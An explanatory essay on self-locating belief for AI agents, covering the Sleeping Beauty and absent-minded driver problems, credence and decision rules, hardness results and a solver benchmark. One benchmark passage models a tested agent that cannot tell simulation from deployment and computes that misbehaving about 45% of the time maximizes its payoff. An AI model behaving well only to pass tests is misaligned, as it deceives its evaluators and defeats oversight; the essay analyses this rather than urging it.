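# Optimizing a policy in training or reasoning at run time: how artificial agents should handle self-locating situations nobody foresaw

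## What is a self-locating situation, and what choice does it put to the builders of an AI agent?

In a self-locating situation, an agent may know what the world is like and still not know which copy, moment or run within it is its own. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) gives the example of a car driven by a human, with an AI on board that takes over only in certain dangerous moments. The car keeps no record of these interventions. Half of all cars have careful drivers, who will get into one such moment, and half have careless drivers, who will get into two. The AI has just taken over. What probability should it give to its driver being careful?

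The number matters for what the AI does next. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a driver asleep at the wheel, a car that stores no data about such events (perhaps to spare its owner embarrassment or higher insurance rates), and an AI that must judge when to give back control. Even if the AI knows everything about the fleet, including how many drivers are bad and how often they get into trouble, it cannot tell whether this is the car's only intervention, the first of two, or the second.

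### One half or one third?

Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, asked the same question about a person. Researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. On Heads they wake her once, on Monday. On Tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking a drug makes her forget it. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin fell Heads? Heads corresponds to a careful driver, Tails to a careless one, a waking to an intervention, and the drug to the missing log.

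The case for 1/2 starts with the probability of a careful driver before the car left the factory, which was 1/2. Every car has at least one intervention, so it was certain from the start that the AI would take over some day. The fact that it now has therefore rules nothing out and gives the AI no reason to move from 1/2.

The argument for 1/3 is based on counting interventions. In 1,000 cars, the 500 careful drivers produce 500 interventions and the 500 careless drivers produce 1,000. So a third of all interventions happen with a careful driver, and the AI cannot tell the current intervention from the others.

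Elga also has an argument for 1/3 that doesn't rely on long-run frequencies. If Beauty learned that the coin fell Tails, she should give Monday and Tuesday equal credence (degree of belief, expressed as a probability), because the two days would feel the same to her. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in Heads should be 1/2, as for any fair coin not yet tossed, because the researchers could just as well toss the coin after Monday's waking. They need the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. Heads-Monday is therefore as probable as Tails-Monday, which is as probable as Tails-Tuesday, so each gets 1/3.

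A halfer (someone who answers 1/2) runs into trouble when she learns that it is Monday. If she gave 1/2 to Heads and 1/4 to each Tails waking, ordinary conditioning raises her credence in Heads to 2/3, which is strange for a coin that has not yet been tossed. She can stay at 1/2 instead, but only by giving up ordinary conditioning. This is called "double" halving, and the formal work uses this version. Thirders face an oddity too, which Elga accepts. Beauty's credence in Heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has learned nothing new about the world and has not yet taken the drug. Conitzer and Oesterheld, writing 23 years after Elga, still describe the answer as unsettled.

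### The terms, applied to the car

The formal vocabulary comes from game theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) represents these situations as trees. In the car's tree, chance first picks the driver. The careful branch then has one decision point and the careless branch has two in a row. An information set is a set of decision points that look the same to the agent, so it must act by the same rule at all of them. The car's three decision points form a single information set. Imperfect recall means that the agent lacks information it held earlier, or that its copies do not share what they know. For example, at a careless driver's second intervention, the AI no longer knows that there was a first. Halpern's *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2006) argues that whether Beauty has perfect recall depends partly on how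 one models her, and that the real issue is asynchrony, meaning that she cannot tell how much time has passed.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each information set. If the AI can either hand the wheel back or keep it, the car's whole policy is one number, the probability of handing it back. The policy cannot be "hand back the first time, keep it the second", because the AI cannot tell the two occasions apart. The number can also lie between 0 and 1. Tewolde and colleagues point out that an agent with imperfect recall may have to randomize to do well. For example, a recommender that runs on many phones, out of contact with one another, learns very little if every copy shows the same content. The ex ante value of a policy is its expected utility, judged before the agent starts to act. For the car, that is the average result over the fleet, judged before the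 cars leave the factory.

The two rules for credences are thirding and halving. The reach weight of a decision point is the expected number of times the agent reaches it under a given policy. Thirding sets the credence in a point to its reach weight divided by the total for its information set. Each of the car's three points has reach weight 1/2, so the total is 3/2 and the careful driver gets 1/3. Philosophers know a close relative of this rule as the self-indication assumption. Halving keeps the probability of each whole history that contains the observation, then splits it among the matching positions in that history. Both of the car's histories contain an intervention, so the careful driver keeps 1/2, and the careless driver's 1/2 is split into 1/4 for each of its two positions.

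Thirding and halving are methods, and the fractions they give depend on the case, as Conitzer (2015) stresses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* If careless drivers got into four dangerous moments, thirding would give a probability of 1/5 that the driver is careful, while halving would still give 1/2. Thirding's result can also depend on the AI's policy. Suppose careless drivers get into two dangerous moments, as before, but the AI could also immobilize the car for good, and did so with probability q at each intervention. The second moment would then come only with probability 1 − q, and thirding would give a probability of 1/(3 − q) that the driver is careful, which rises from 1/3 to 1/2 as q goes from 0 to 1.

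To decide what to do, the agent needs a decision rule as well as a credence, and the literature has two main ones. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed what happens at all other decision points. A car that runs on CDT treats its behaviour at a careless driver's other intervention as given. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that it would be the best news to learn it had chosen, including what that shows about copies that choose alike. A car that runs on EDT infers that if it keeps the wheel now, it also keeps it at the other intervention.

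A credence–decision pairing combines a rule for assigning credences with a rule for making decisions. A small game from Conitzer, adapted here to the car, shows how much the combination matters. Handing the wheel back to a careful driver is worth 3, keeping it from a careless driver is worth 2 each time, and everything else is worth 0. In a variant, handing the wheel back to a careful driver is worth 5. The first row of the table gives the ex ante value of always acting a given way, and the other rows give the value of each act under each pairing.

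| | Hand back (worth 3) | Hand back (worth 5) | Keep the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante value | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Thirding with CDT | 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Halving with EDT | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Halving with CDT | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Thirding with EDT | 1 | 1.67 | 2.67 |

With the first payoff, the fleet does better if the AI keeps the wheel. Halving with CDT gets this wrong because it gives too little weight to the careless driver's two interventions. With the second payoff, the fleet does better if the AI hands the wheel back. Thirding with EDT gets this wrong because it counts those two interventions twice, once in the credence and once in the decision. The other two pairings, halving with EDT and thirding with CDT, agree with the fleet average both times. Conitzer and Oesterheld say this pattern holds "to a first approximation". It can fail, for instance, when an EDT agent takes its choice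 in one information set as evidence about its choice in another, very similar one. Even so, comparing how well a halfer's and a thirder's decisions turn out is not a reliable test of their credences, because the results depend as much on the decision rule as on the credence.

### How software gets into such positions

Putting a person in Beauty's place requires a drug and a consenting subject, whereas an AI system's designers decide what it remembers. Conitzer describes a range from systems that forget everything immediately to systems whose nodes instantly share all data about all users. Privacy is one reason to make a system forget. A system that deletes its records will face the same decision again without knowing that it has faced it before.

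Copying an agent has the same effect, even if the agent forgets nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine an AI system that half of all households install on one device and the other half on two. Each running installation can estimate the probability that it is the only one in its house, and the numbers are the same as in the car example. A similar situation arises when many users run the same program at once and the instances do not have access to the same information. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) likens the context window of current agents, the stretch of text a language model can take in at one time, to a limited working memory. Two sessions of one model have separate windows, and unless someone links them, neither contains what happened in the other.

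Testing can also put an agent in a self-locating situation. A market regulator that wants to stop a harmful trading strategy could place copies of trading agents in a simulated exchange, where the strategy is easier to spot, and impose real fines for what they do there. An agent about to trade would then have to consider that it might be in the simulated exchange. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe an opponent who, with probability 1/2, simulates the agent once before the real encounter. The agent therefore faces its decision either once or twice, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

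Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, explain why this doubt counts as self-locating. An AI agent that knows its opponent runs simulations already has an accurate view of the world but doesn't know its own place in it, whereas a person who found out that she lived in a simulation would have to change her whole view of the world.

### Two ways to build the agent

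The builders can deal with all this before deployment through training-time policy optimization, which adjusts the policy to raise its ex ante value on the training situations, as reinforcement learning does. For the car, engineers would simulate many drivers of both kinds, score each driver's whole history, and shift the probability of handing back towards whatever scored better. They don't need to specify a probability of 1/2 or 1/3, or know about the Sleeping Beauty problem.

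The builders can instead leave the choice to run-time deliberation, in which the deployed agent reasons from its current input about where it is and what to do. The car's AI would use what it knows about drivers to estimate how probable a careful one is, then weigh its two actions using that estimate. A language model does this reasoning in its context, as text it produces before it acts. Such an agent needs a rule for assigning credences and a rule for making decisions, whether its builders wrote them in or it learned them in training.

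Conitzer suggests that if halving and thirding can each lead to good decisions when paired with the right decision theory, then for practical purposes it may not matter which one a designer picks. He adds that one could go further, skipping probabilistic beliefs altogether and analysing directly which policies are most effective. He does not take that step, because keeping belief and decision separate can help a great deal in complex environments.

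Conitzer and Oesterheld face the same choice when they discuss programs that can read each other's code. One can treat the designers as the players and ask which program they should submit, without asking how the program itself should reason. They grant that this may be the appropriate standpoint, since people are in fact the designers. But they also want an account from the program's point of view, partly because a learning system would ideally work out on its own which strategy to use.

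### Situations that training never contained

The designers' standpoint is easiest to apply when the designers know the decision tree. An unanticipated situation is one that never arose in training, and the designers have more information about some of these situations than others.

Sometimes the training simulator could have generated the situation but never did. A self-driving car can meet, in Conitzer's words, "exponentially many possible scenarios", and a training run samples only some of them. For example, a simulator that combines drivers, weather, loads and faults could produce a careless driver on black ice, with a trailer and a dead camera, yet never do so during training. The builders' tree has a branch for this case, and the ex ante value includes it, weighted by its small probability, but the trained policy has no experience of it.

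In other cases the type of situation is familiar but the numbers are new. For example, the company might start selling in a country where only a tenth of drivers are careless, but each careless driver gets into five dangerous moments. Thirding now gives a probability of about 0.64 that the driver is careful, and halving gives 0.9. If the AI's input doesn't show the country, interventions there look like those at home, and the AI has to treat them alike. If the input does show the country, the AI is at an information set that it never visited in training.

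The hardest cases lie outside the builders' model. Suppose an insurer copies the AI out of a wrecked car and replays the last dangerous moment a few hundred times, with small changes, to find out who was at fault. From then on, an AI that finds itself taking over may be on a road or on the insurer's server. The builders never considered replays, so their tree has no branch for the server. They set no probability for a replay, no number of repetitions and no utility for its outcome, so the ex ante value they worked to raise does not cover it.

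## If the builders foresee the situation, does optimizing the policy settle what to do?

Suppose the builders know the whole decision tree, including the places where the agent will lose track of its position. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives a small example that is now standard in game theory, the absent-minded driver. A man in a bar plans his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he must leave the highway at the second exit. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

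Absentmindedness, in the technical sense, means that a single path runs through the same information set more than once. The car whose AI keeps no log also has this property on the careless driver's branch.

### The best plan

The driver's policy is one number, the probability c of continuing at a junction. He takes the first exit with probability 1 − c, takes the second with probability c(1 − c), and reaches the motel with probability c². The ex ante value is therefore 4c(1 − c) + c², or 4c − 3c².

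If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Tossing a fair coin at each junction gets him 1.25 on average. The slope of the curve, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where his average payoff peaks at 4/3. With this policy he gets home on two trips in nine, sleeps at the motel on four and ends up in the disastrous area on three.

Randomizing helps because the driver needs to act differently at two junctions that he can't tell apart. He has to toss a coin afresh at each junction, because a single toss in the bar would only commit him to always exiting or always continuing, and his expected payoff would be an average of 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell (1957) with the proof that randomizing is needed only when there is absentmindedness, meaning that some path passes through the same information set more than once. Otherwise, some deterministic policy does at least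 as well as every randomized one.

### Why the driver seems to have reason to change his mind

Suppose a driver cannot randomize and has therefore planned to continue. When he reaches a junction, he gives probability 1/2 to its being the second, because his plan takes him through both junctions on every trip. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, against 1 for continuing, so he wants to exit. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he would have done so at the first junction, so this must be the first and he should continue, which returns him to his original plan and starts the same reasoning again.

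Coin tosses don't remove the problem. Suppose the driver plans to continue at each junction with probability 2/3, and let α be his credence that he is at the first junction. He reaches the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so thirding gives α = 3/5. At a junction, he considers switching to a new probability c, to use there and at any later junction. This is worth 4c − 3c² from the first junction and 4 − 3c from the second. Weighted by α and 1 − α, the total is highest at c = (7α − 3)/(6α), which is 1/3 when α = 3/5. He calculates that the switch raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Yet a driver who used c = 1/3 from the start would average only 1, compared with 4/3 for c = 2/3.

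Nothing happened on the road to justify a change of plan. The driver knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and he wants the same things as before. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a conflict between the principle that one should not revise a plan without new information or preferences and the principle that one should always maximize expected payoff given one's beliefs. The only policy he would keep after this kind of review is to exit with probability 5/9, which has an ex ante value of 32/27, or about 1.19.

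He goes wrong by using a sum that counts the trips with two junctions twice, just as thirding with EDT counted the careless driver's interventions twice in the car example.

### Planning and acting

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. They separate a planning stage, before the driver sets out, from an action stage, when he is at a junction. They hold that the considerations at the two stages don't contradict each other, but differ because the driver controls less at a junction. He chooses c for the whole trip while in the bar, whereas at a junction he "can determine the action only there" and should take his behaviour at the other junction as fixed.

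Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability c = 2/3 at the other junction, and has credence 3/5 that he is at the first. Exiting is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so its expected value is 8/5. If he continues from the first junction, he exits at the second a third of the time and otherwise reaches the motel, which is worth 2 on average. Continuing from the second is worth 1. The expected value of continuing is therefore 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, so he gains nothing by leaving the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had worked out the same resolution in their own paper, after discussions with Aumann and Myerson, but they did not regard it as the only acceptable one.

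But a policy can pass this test at a junction without being the best one. Wei Dai, in a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, lists how the two standards relate. If the driver can randomize, the best plan always passes the test at the action stage, as *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann and co-authors, 1997) also notes, but worse policies can pass too. If he can't randomize, no policy in this example passes. A driver who plans to continue would rather exit, as above, and a driver who plans to exit knows he is at the first junction, where continuing once and then exiting would give a payoff of 4. Aumann and his co-authors accept that reasoning at the junction cannot always pick out the best plan, and they leave coordinating on it to the planning stage.

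Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) reply in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that this is plausible, but they see no compelling reason to treat it as the only way to understand the problem. They ask why the driver should believe that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will reason the same way in identical circumstances a few minutes later. They also describe a version in which a computer program works out the rational policy at each junction and asks the driver to confirm it. If he types Y, the program carries out the policy. If he types N, it erases itself and leaves behind a program that continues with some other fixed probability at this junction and any later one. If the program returns c = 2/3 and the driver assumes that he typed Y at any earlier junction, typing N has a higher expected payoff for some replacement probabilities (1/3 is one, by the sum above), even though it seems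 that a rational driver should always type Y.

People disagree mostly about how the driver should reason on the road, and much less about which policy he should have. In their first paper, Piccione and Rubinstein called commitment to the best ex ante policy "obviously the normative rule of behavior". They also mention arguments by Binmore and by Lipman that a different policy is reasonable.

### What the objective leaves out

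Piccione and Rubinstein distinguish two readings of an information set. It can be a point where the agent decides, or a point where it carries out a decision already made. The second reading fits an agent whose policy was optimized in training, because the builders do the planning and the deployed agent draws its action from the probabilities set in training. Isbell described a similar case in 1957, in which the decision maker is an organization whose agents share its interests and act on separate occasions, and the policy is the set of instructions it gives them. A company that ships many copies of one program fits that description fairly well.

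The objective, 4c − 3c², contains no α, so it doesn't depend on any credence about location. At c = 2/3, a thirder would put the driver at the first junction with probability 3/5 and a halfer with probability 2/3, but two engineers who disagree about this can still train the same policy, as they could for the car. They also don't have to decide whether a driver at a junction controls one action or two.

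The engineers do have to score whole trips. If their software logs one record per junction, attaches the trip's final payoff to each record, and averages over the records, trips with two junctions count twice. The average becomes (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), which peaks at about c = 0.53. A commenter under Wei Dai's post derived this expression as the driver's expected payoff at a junction and pointed out the double counting. The resulting policy has an ex ante value of about 1.28, so the mistake is small here, but it shows that engineers can reintroduce the counting problem through their bookkeeping without discussing credences.

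So if the builders have foreseen a situation and scored it correctly, the best ex ante policy settles what to do, though they still have to find that policy.

### From the driver to a general polynomial

The driver's problem needed one variable and a little calculus. The general case has the same form. The probability of each ending of the tree is the product of the chance probabilities and the agent's own action probabilities along the path to it. The ex ante value is the sum, over all endings, of each ending's probability times its utility. If a path passes through an information set several times, the same unknown probability appears several times in the product, which is why the driver's problem contained c². The value is therefore a polynomial in the action probabilities, and its degree is at most the largest number of decisions on any path.

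The unknowns are the action probabilities, which at each information set must be non-negative and add up to 1. The allowed values at each information set form a simplex, which is a line segment for two actions, a triangle for three, and so on. A policy consists of one point from each simplex, and optimizing it means choosing these points jointly to maximize a polynomial.

The translation also works in the other direction, as Tewolde and colleagues showed in 2023. For example, the polynomial 2x²y − 3xyz, with each variable between 0 and 1, can be turned into a decision problem. Chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. Each occurrence of a variable in a term becomes a decision point, and all the occurrences of x belong to one information set. If the agent goes left at every point of the chosen term, it receives twice the term's coefficient, and otherwise it receives nothing.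 The ex ante value of the agent's policy is then exactly the polynomial. An efficient method for finding the best policy under imperfect recall could therefore efficiently maximize any polynomial whose variables are limited to such ranges, which is known to be a hard problem.

### What the hardness results rule out

The best policy for a single agent with perfect recall can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether some policy reaches a given target value is NP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, and most computer scientists think none exists. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for trees with a single information set and a depth of three, where the difficulty comes from the number of actions. It is also NP-hard without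 absentmindedness, in trees of depth four with two actions per information set.

Settling for a nearly optimal policy does not make the general problem tractable. An ideal approximation procedure would get within any chosen fraction ε of the range between the worst and the best value, in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/ε. The 2023 paper shows that no such procedure exists unless NP = ZPP, meaning unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP without error in expected polynomial time, which few researchers believe. A related result shows that even coarse approximation is hard. For any fixed margin below 1/8, on a utility scale from 0 to 1, it is NP-complete to distinguish trees in which some policy reaches a target from trees in which every policy misses it by at least that margin.

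*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports in its survey of known results that finding the exact optimum is even harder, partly because some small problems have solutions with irrational probabilities, which cannot be written as fractions.

All of these are worst-case results. They show that no efficient method works on every tree, but the trees builders would actually meet could be easier. Computers can also efficiently find a first-order optimum, a weaker goal than the best policy. At a first-order optimum, the value has no upward slope in any allowed direction. These policies are also the equilibria of an agent that pairs thirding with CDT.

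### How the methods do in practice

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first benchmark for such problems, to see how hard they are in practice. It has 61 instances of three types of problem, with trees ranging from under a hundred nodes to 23 million.

In the simulation problems, a tester runs an agent in a simulation that it can't distinguish from reality, and deploys it only if it behaves well there. In the simplest example, the deployed agent gets 1 for good behaviour and 10 for bad. Before deployment, the tester runs a first simulation with probability 4/5 and, if the agent behaves well, a second with the same probability. Bad behaviour in a simulation ends the game with a payoff of 0. An agent that behaves well with probability g reaches deployment with probability 0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g² and, once deployed,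 earns 10 − 9g on average. Its expected payoff is the product of the two, a cubic that peaks at about 2.43 near g = 0.55, compared with 1 for always behaving well and 2 for never doing so. The larger instances have several test scenarios and several rounds of deployment.

In the second type, which deals with privacy, an agent searches a network of people for suitable candidates, such as blood donors. Suitable people tend to be connected to one another. The agent remembers the suitable people it finds but must forget everyone it found unsuitable, because that information is sensitive. Tewolde and colleagues compare this to playing Battleship while remembering hits and forgetting misses. They also include a third type, random trees with payoffs drawn between 0 and 1, partly as a check against hand-picked examples.

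They ran Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum (up to a tiny tolerance) if it finishes. The other methods only search for a first-order optimum. Projected gradient descent moves the probabilities a small step in the direction that raises the value, then shifts them back to the nearest valid distribution. AMSGrad is a variant that adapts its step sizes. Regret matching comes from game-playing research. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, and it makes the probabilities proportional to the positive totals. It has no step size to tune. A version called RM+ resets negative totals to zero.

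Each run had a limit of four hours (twelve for the three largest privacy problems) and 6,000 iterations. The first-order methods started from 12 random policies on each problem, and the results are medians.

| Method | Converged (% of instances) | Reached the best value any method found (% of instances) |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9 | 36.1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1 | 44.3 |
| AMSGrad | 98.4 | 60.7 |
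| Regret matching | 83.6 | 70.5 |
| RM+ | 90.2 | 70.5 |

Gurobi finished on 17 of the 61 instances. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on the other types above about 20,000, and on the largest problems it produced no policy. Even where it succeeded, it was slow. On a privacy problem with about a thousand nodes, it took 84 seconds, while gradient descent found the same value in 0.13 seconds.

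RM+ was generally faster than gradient descent. On a simulation problem with four million nodes, both reached a value of 14.01, RM+ in 7 minutes and gradient descent in 45. On a random tree with 18 million nodes, both reached 0.97, RM+ in 24 minutes and gradient descent in two and a half hours. Where both methods finish, the running times in the main results table differ by less than a factor of ten, and gradient descent is sometimes faster on small trees, so these times don't show the advantage that Tewolde and colleagues say is often "orders of magnitude". The larger differences appear where gradient descent runs out of time. On a privacy problem with 2.2 million nodes, RM+ met the required tolerance in a little over three hours, but after four hours gradient descent was still more than a thousand times further from a first-order optimum than the tolerance allowed.

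On that problem RM+ also found the better policy, worth 16.36 against 16.20. Its policies are usually worth at least as much as those found by gradient descent, though on one random tree with 35,000 nodes, for example, it reached 0.92 and gradient descent 0.95. AMSGrad was the strongest alternative. It converged on all but one instance and often led on the random trees, but on the large privacy problems it tended to stop early at a worse policy (15.87 on the problem where RM+ reached 16.36). It also had an advantage because Tewolde and colleagues tried 27 settings for it and counted only the best for each problem.

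For the instances in their main table that Gurobi solved, every first-order method also found the global optimum. That is encouraging for training a policy directly, but those instances are small. On a random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when it ran out of time, while RM+ settled at 0.65 and gradient descent reached only 0.55. Tewolde and colleagues also construct problems in which both families of methods are very likely to get stuck at an arbitrarily poor policy. Nobody knows the optimum for the largest trees, so we can tell which method did best there but not how much value they all missed.

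The benchmark also gives every method more than the builders of a real agent would usually have. The complete tree is in memory, with every chance probability and payoff specified, and each information set has its own adjustable probabilities. At each step the program goes down and back up the whole tree to compute the exact slope. Tewolde and colleagues leave problems too large for this computation to future work and suggest reinforcement learning for them.

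## Does the training algorithm use self-locating credences without naming them?

Gradient descent, regret matching and related methods use the slope of the ex ante value, which measures how fast the value would rise if one action became slightly more probable at one information set. An engineer can train on this slope without considering where the agent is. But apart from a common factor, computing it is the same calculation that a thirder who follows CDT would make at a junction.

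### The slope, one decision point at a time

Suppose training raises the probability of action a at information set I by a tiny amount. If I contains several decision points, the product rule of calculus splits the effect on the ex ante value into one term for each of them:

*slope for a at I = sum, over the points h in I, of (reach weight of h) × (value of taking a at h once, and following the old policy everywhere else)*

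The 2023 paper by Tewolde and colleagues proves this as a lemma. The 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues relies on the lemma to treat the policies its methods look for as CDT equilibria.

For the absent-minded driver, the first junction has reach weight 1 and the second has reach weight c. Continuing once from the first junction takes him to the second, where his old policy is worth 4 − 3c. Continuing from the second takes him to the motel, worth 1. The slope for continuing is therefore 1 × (4 − 3c) + c × 1, or 4 − 2c. Exiting is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so its slope is 4c. Training can raise one probability only by lowering the other, so the difference between the slopes determines which way training moves c. That difference is 4 − 6c, the slope of the driver's ex ante curve, which is zero at c = 2/3.

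Dividing both slopes by the total reach weight, 1 + c, turns the weights into 1/(1 + c) and c/(1 + c), which are the thirding credences in the two junctions. At c = 2/3 these are 3/5 and 2/5, and both slopes go from 8/3 to 8/5, the expected payoff that Aumann, Hart and Perry's driver calculates for either action. The values in the sum are the ones CDT uses, since each is calculated on the assumption that the agent departs from its policy at one point only.

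Training changes the driver's behaviour at both junctions together, but CDT's question about changing one junction alone still comes up because the steps are small. If he raises c by a small amount δ at the first junction only, his expected payoff changes by (4 − 3c)δ. If he raises it at the second only, the payoff changes by −3cδ. Raising it at both changes the payoff by the sum of these, (4 − 6c)δ, less 3δ² for trips on which both changes matter. With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the sum is 0.01 and the 3δ² term is 0.0003. Tewolde and colleagues say that a small change at every point of an information set resembles what EDT considers, and that CDT's one-off changes capture its dominant effect.

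The credences change with the policy during training. If training starts at c = 0.5 and each step adds a tenth of the difference between the slopes, c rises to 0.6, 0.64 and 0.656, approaching 2/3. A thirder's credence in being at the first junction would meanwhile fall from 0.667 to 0.625, 0.610 and 0.604, approaching 0.6. Training requires only the values of c.

### Why the best policy passes the test at the junction

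A policy is locally optimal if, at every information set it has some chance of reaching, it uses only actions that a thirder following CDT would rank highest. Every policy with the highest possible ex ante value is locally optimal, and the slope gives a short proof. If a policy sometimes takes action b at an information set where action a ranks higher, shifting a little probability from b to a changes the ex ante value at a rate equal to the total reach weight of the set times the advantage of a over b. Both numbers are positive, so a small enough shift improves the policy, which means the original didn't have the highest possible ex ante value. Piccione and Rubinstein proved a result of this kind in 1997.

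At a first-order optimum, all actions the policy uses at an information set have the same slope, and no unused action has a larger one. Dividing every slope at the set by the same total doesn't change these comparisons, so the first-order optima are exactly the locally optimal policies. If the policy never reaches an information set, all the slopes there are zero and neither condition restricts the policy there.

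The converse fails, because a locally optimal policy can be far from the best. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent has three buttons, L, C and R, and may have to press twice without knowing which press it is on. Later it chooses between X and Y. Pressing L, then R, then choosing X gives a reward of 5. Pressing R at once and then choosing Y gives 1, and everything else gives 0. An agent that always presses C gets 0, and switching to another single button would not help, because the reward of 5 requires both L and R. An agent that presses R and chooses Y gets 1, and small changes to its policy only lower its reward. The best policy is to press L or R with equal probability each time and always choose X, which gives an average reward of 1.25.

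*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) adds a policeman to the driver's highway. The driver is now fleeing, and gets 1 if she escapes. The policeman waits at the first exit with probability q and on the highway otherwise, and a camera catches anyone who takes the second exit. If she continues with probability c at each exit, she escapes with probability c²q + (1 − c)(1 − q). This curve bends upwards in c, so randomizing is always worse for her than the better of exiting at once (c = 0) and always continuing (c = 1). The game therefore has no ordinary Nash equilibrium in which each player sets such probabilities. The paper instead defines an equilibrium in which players can reconsider only their current action, and proves that every finite game has one.

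In this game c comes out at about 0.62 and q at about 0.45, and the driver escapes 38% of the time. With the policeman's q fixed, no other value of c gives her a lower escape rate. She would escape 45% of the time by always continuing and 55% by always exiting. A thirder who follows CDT and expects herself to use c = 0.62 finds the two actions equally good and has no reason to change. Gradient ascent would also stay at c = 0.62 if it started exactly there, but from any other starting point it would move away, towards always continuing or always exiting. An optimizer follows the slope from one policy to the next, whereas the test at the junction only checks the policy the agent already expects to use.

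The size of a mistake can also differ between the two standpoints. Suppose the builders stop training once no action beats another by more than 0.01 in slope. At an information set with a total reach weight of 0.001, an action could still be better by 10 for an agent that finds itself there. Tewolde and colleagues must assume a lower limit on positive reach weights in their complexity proofs, because otherwise a tiny error in the ex ante calculation can become a huge one from the agent's own standpoint.

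### The four pairings on the driver's highway

The table gives the policy that each pairing would keep on reflection, with the credence in the first junction that goes with it.

| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Credence in the first junction | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding with CDT | 0.667 | 0.60 | 1.333 |
| Halving with EDT | 0.667 | 0.67 | 1.333 |
| Halving with CDT | 0.743 | 0.63 | 1.316 |
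| Thirding with EDT | 0.528 | 0.65 | 1.275 |

Halving with EDT gives c = 2/3. Every possible trip includes at least one junction, so on reaching one, the halfer assigns each trip the same probability he did in the bar. Under EDT, he treats his choice of c as applying at both junctions. His expected payoff is therefore 4c − 3c², the same quantity he would have maximized before setting out.

A halfer who follows CDT splits the probability of each two-junction trip equally between its junctions, which gives him a credence of 1 − c/2 in the first and c/2 in the second. At the best plan's c = 2/3, he values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he wants to continue more often. He values the two actions equally when 3c² − 13c + 8 = 0, at c ≈ 0.743.

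A thirder who follows EDT maximizes (8c − 6c²)/(1 + c), the same average that engineers get if they log one record per junction. The maximum is at c = 0.528, where he expects 1.67, compared with 1.60 under the best plan, although he does worse than that plan on average over many trips. Piccione and Rubinstein's paradox gives a different answer, c = 4/9 (exiting with probability 5/9), because the driver there varies c at both junctions but keeps the credences from his old plan. Under EDT, the credences change along with c.

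Conitzer found a similar pattern for CDT in additive games, where each awakening adds its own payoff to the total. In these games a thirder maximizes the ex ante payout, but a halfer sometimes does not. Unlike in the three-button case, any first-order optimum is also the best policy, because the ex ante value is linear in the action probabilities.

### A defence of 0.53

*Rational updating at the crossroads* (Milano and Perea, 2023) argues that the rational choice on the road is to continue with probability 0.53. The paper divides the drive into two time periods, so each of the three possible trips (to the motel, home or the disastrous area) contains two moments. Before he sets out, the driver regards the two moments of any trip as equally likely. When he sees an exit, he can rule out one of the six combinations of trip and moment, the one in which he has already turned off into the disastrous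 area. Ordinary conditioning on that fact gives him the thirding credences. He then chooses the probability of continuing, c, that maximizes his expected payoff, assuming the same c applies throughout the trip. The result is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53.

They acknowledge that Schwarz reached the same number in 2015 by combining EDT with thirding, but say their own solution doesn't depend on EDT. Their model can also produce 2/3 if the driver updates by a method called imaging. Imaging moves the probability of the moment he has ruled out to the other moment of the same trip, so each trip keeps its original probability, as it does under halving. Conditioning instead spreads that probability over all the remaining possibilities.

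Milano and Perea reject imaging because a bookmaker could exploit it. Take a driver who continues with probability 2/3 and believes, both in the bar and on the road, that he has a 2/3 chance of avoiding the disastrous area. In the bar, the bookmaker offers him a bet that pays 2 if he avoids the area and costs 3.5 if he doesn't. At every junction, the bookmaker offers a reverse bet that costs 1.25 if he avoids the area and pays 3 if he doesn't. The driver values each bet at about 0.17, so he takes them all and loses 0.5 whatever happens. If he avoids the area, he has passed two junctions, so he wins 2 and loses 2.5. If he ends up there, he wins 3 and loses 3.5. Milano and Perea prove that only a driver who updates by conditioning is safe from every scheme of this form. Piccione and Rubinstein had already found a simpler bet that costs a halfer money on average.

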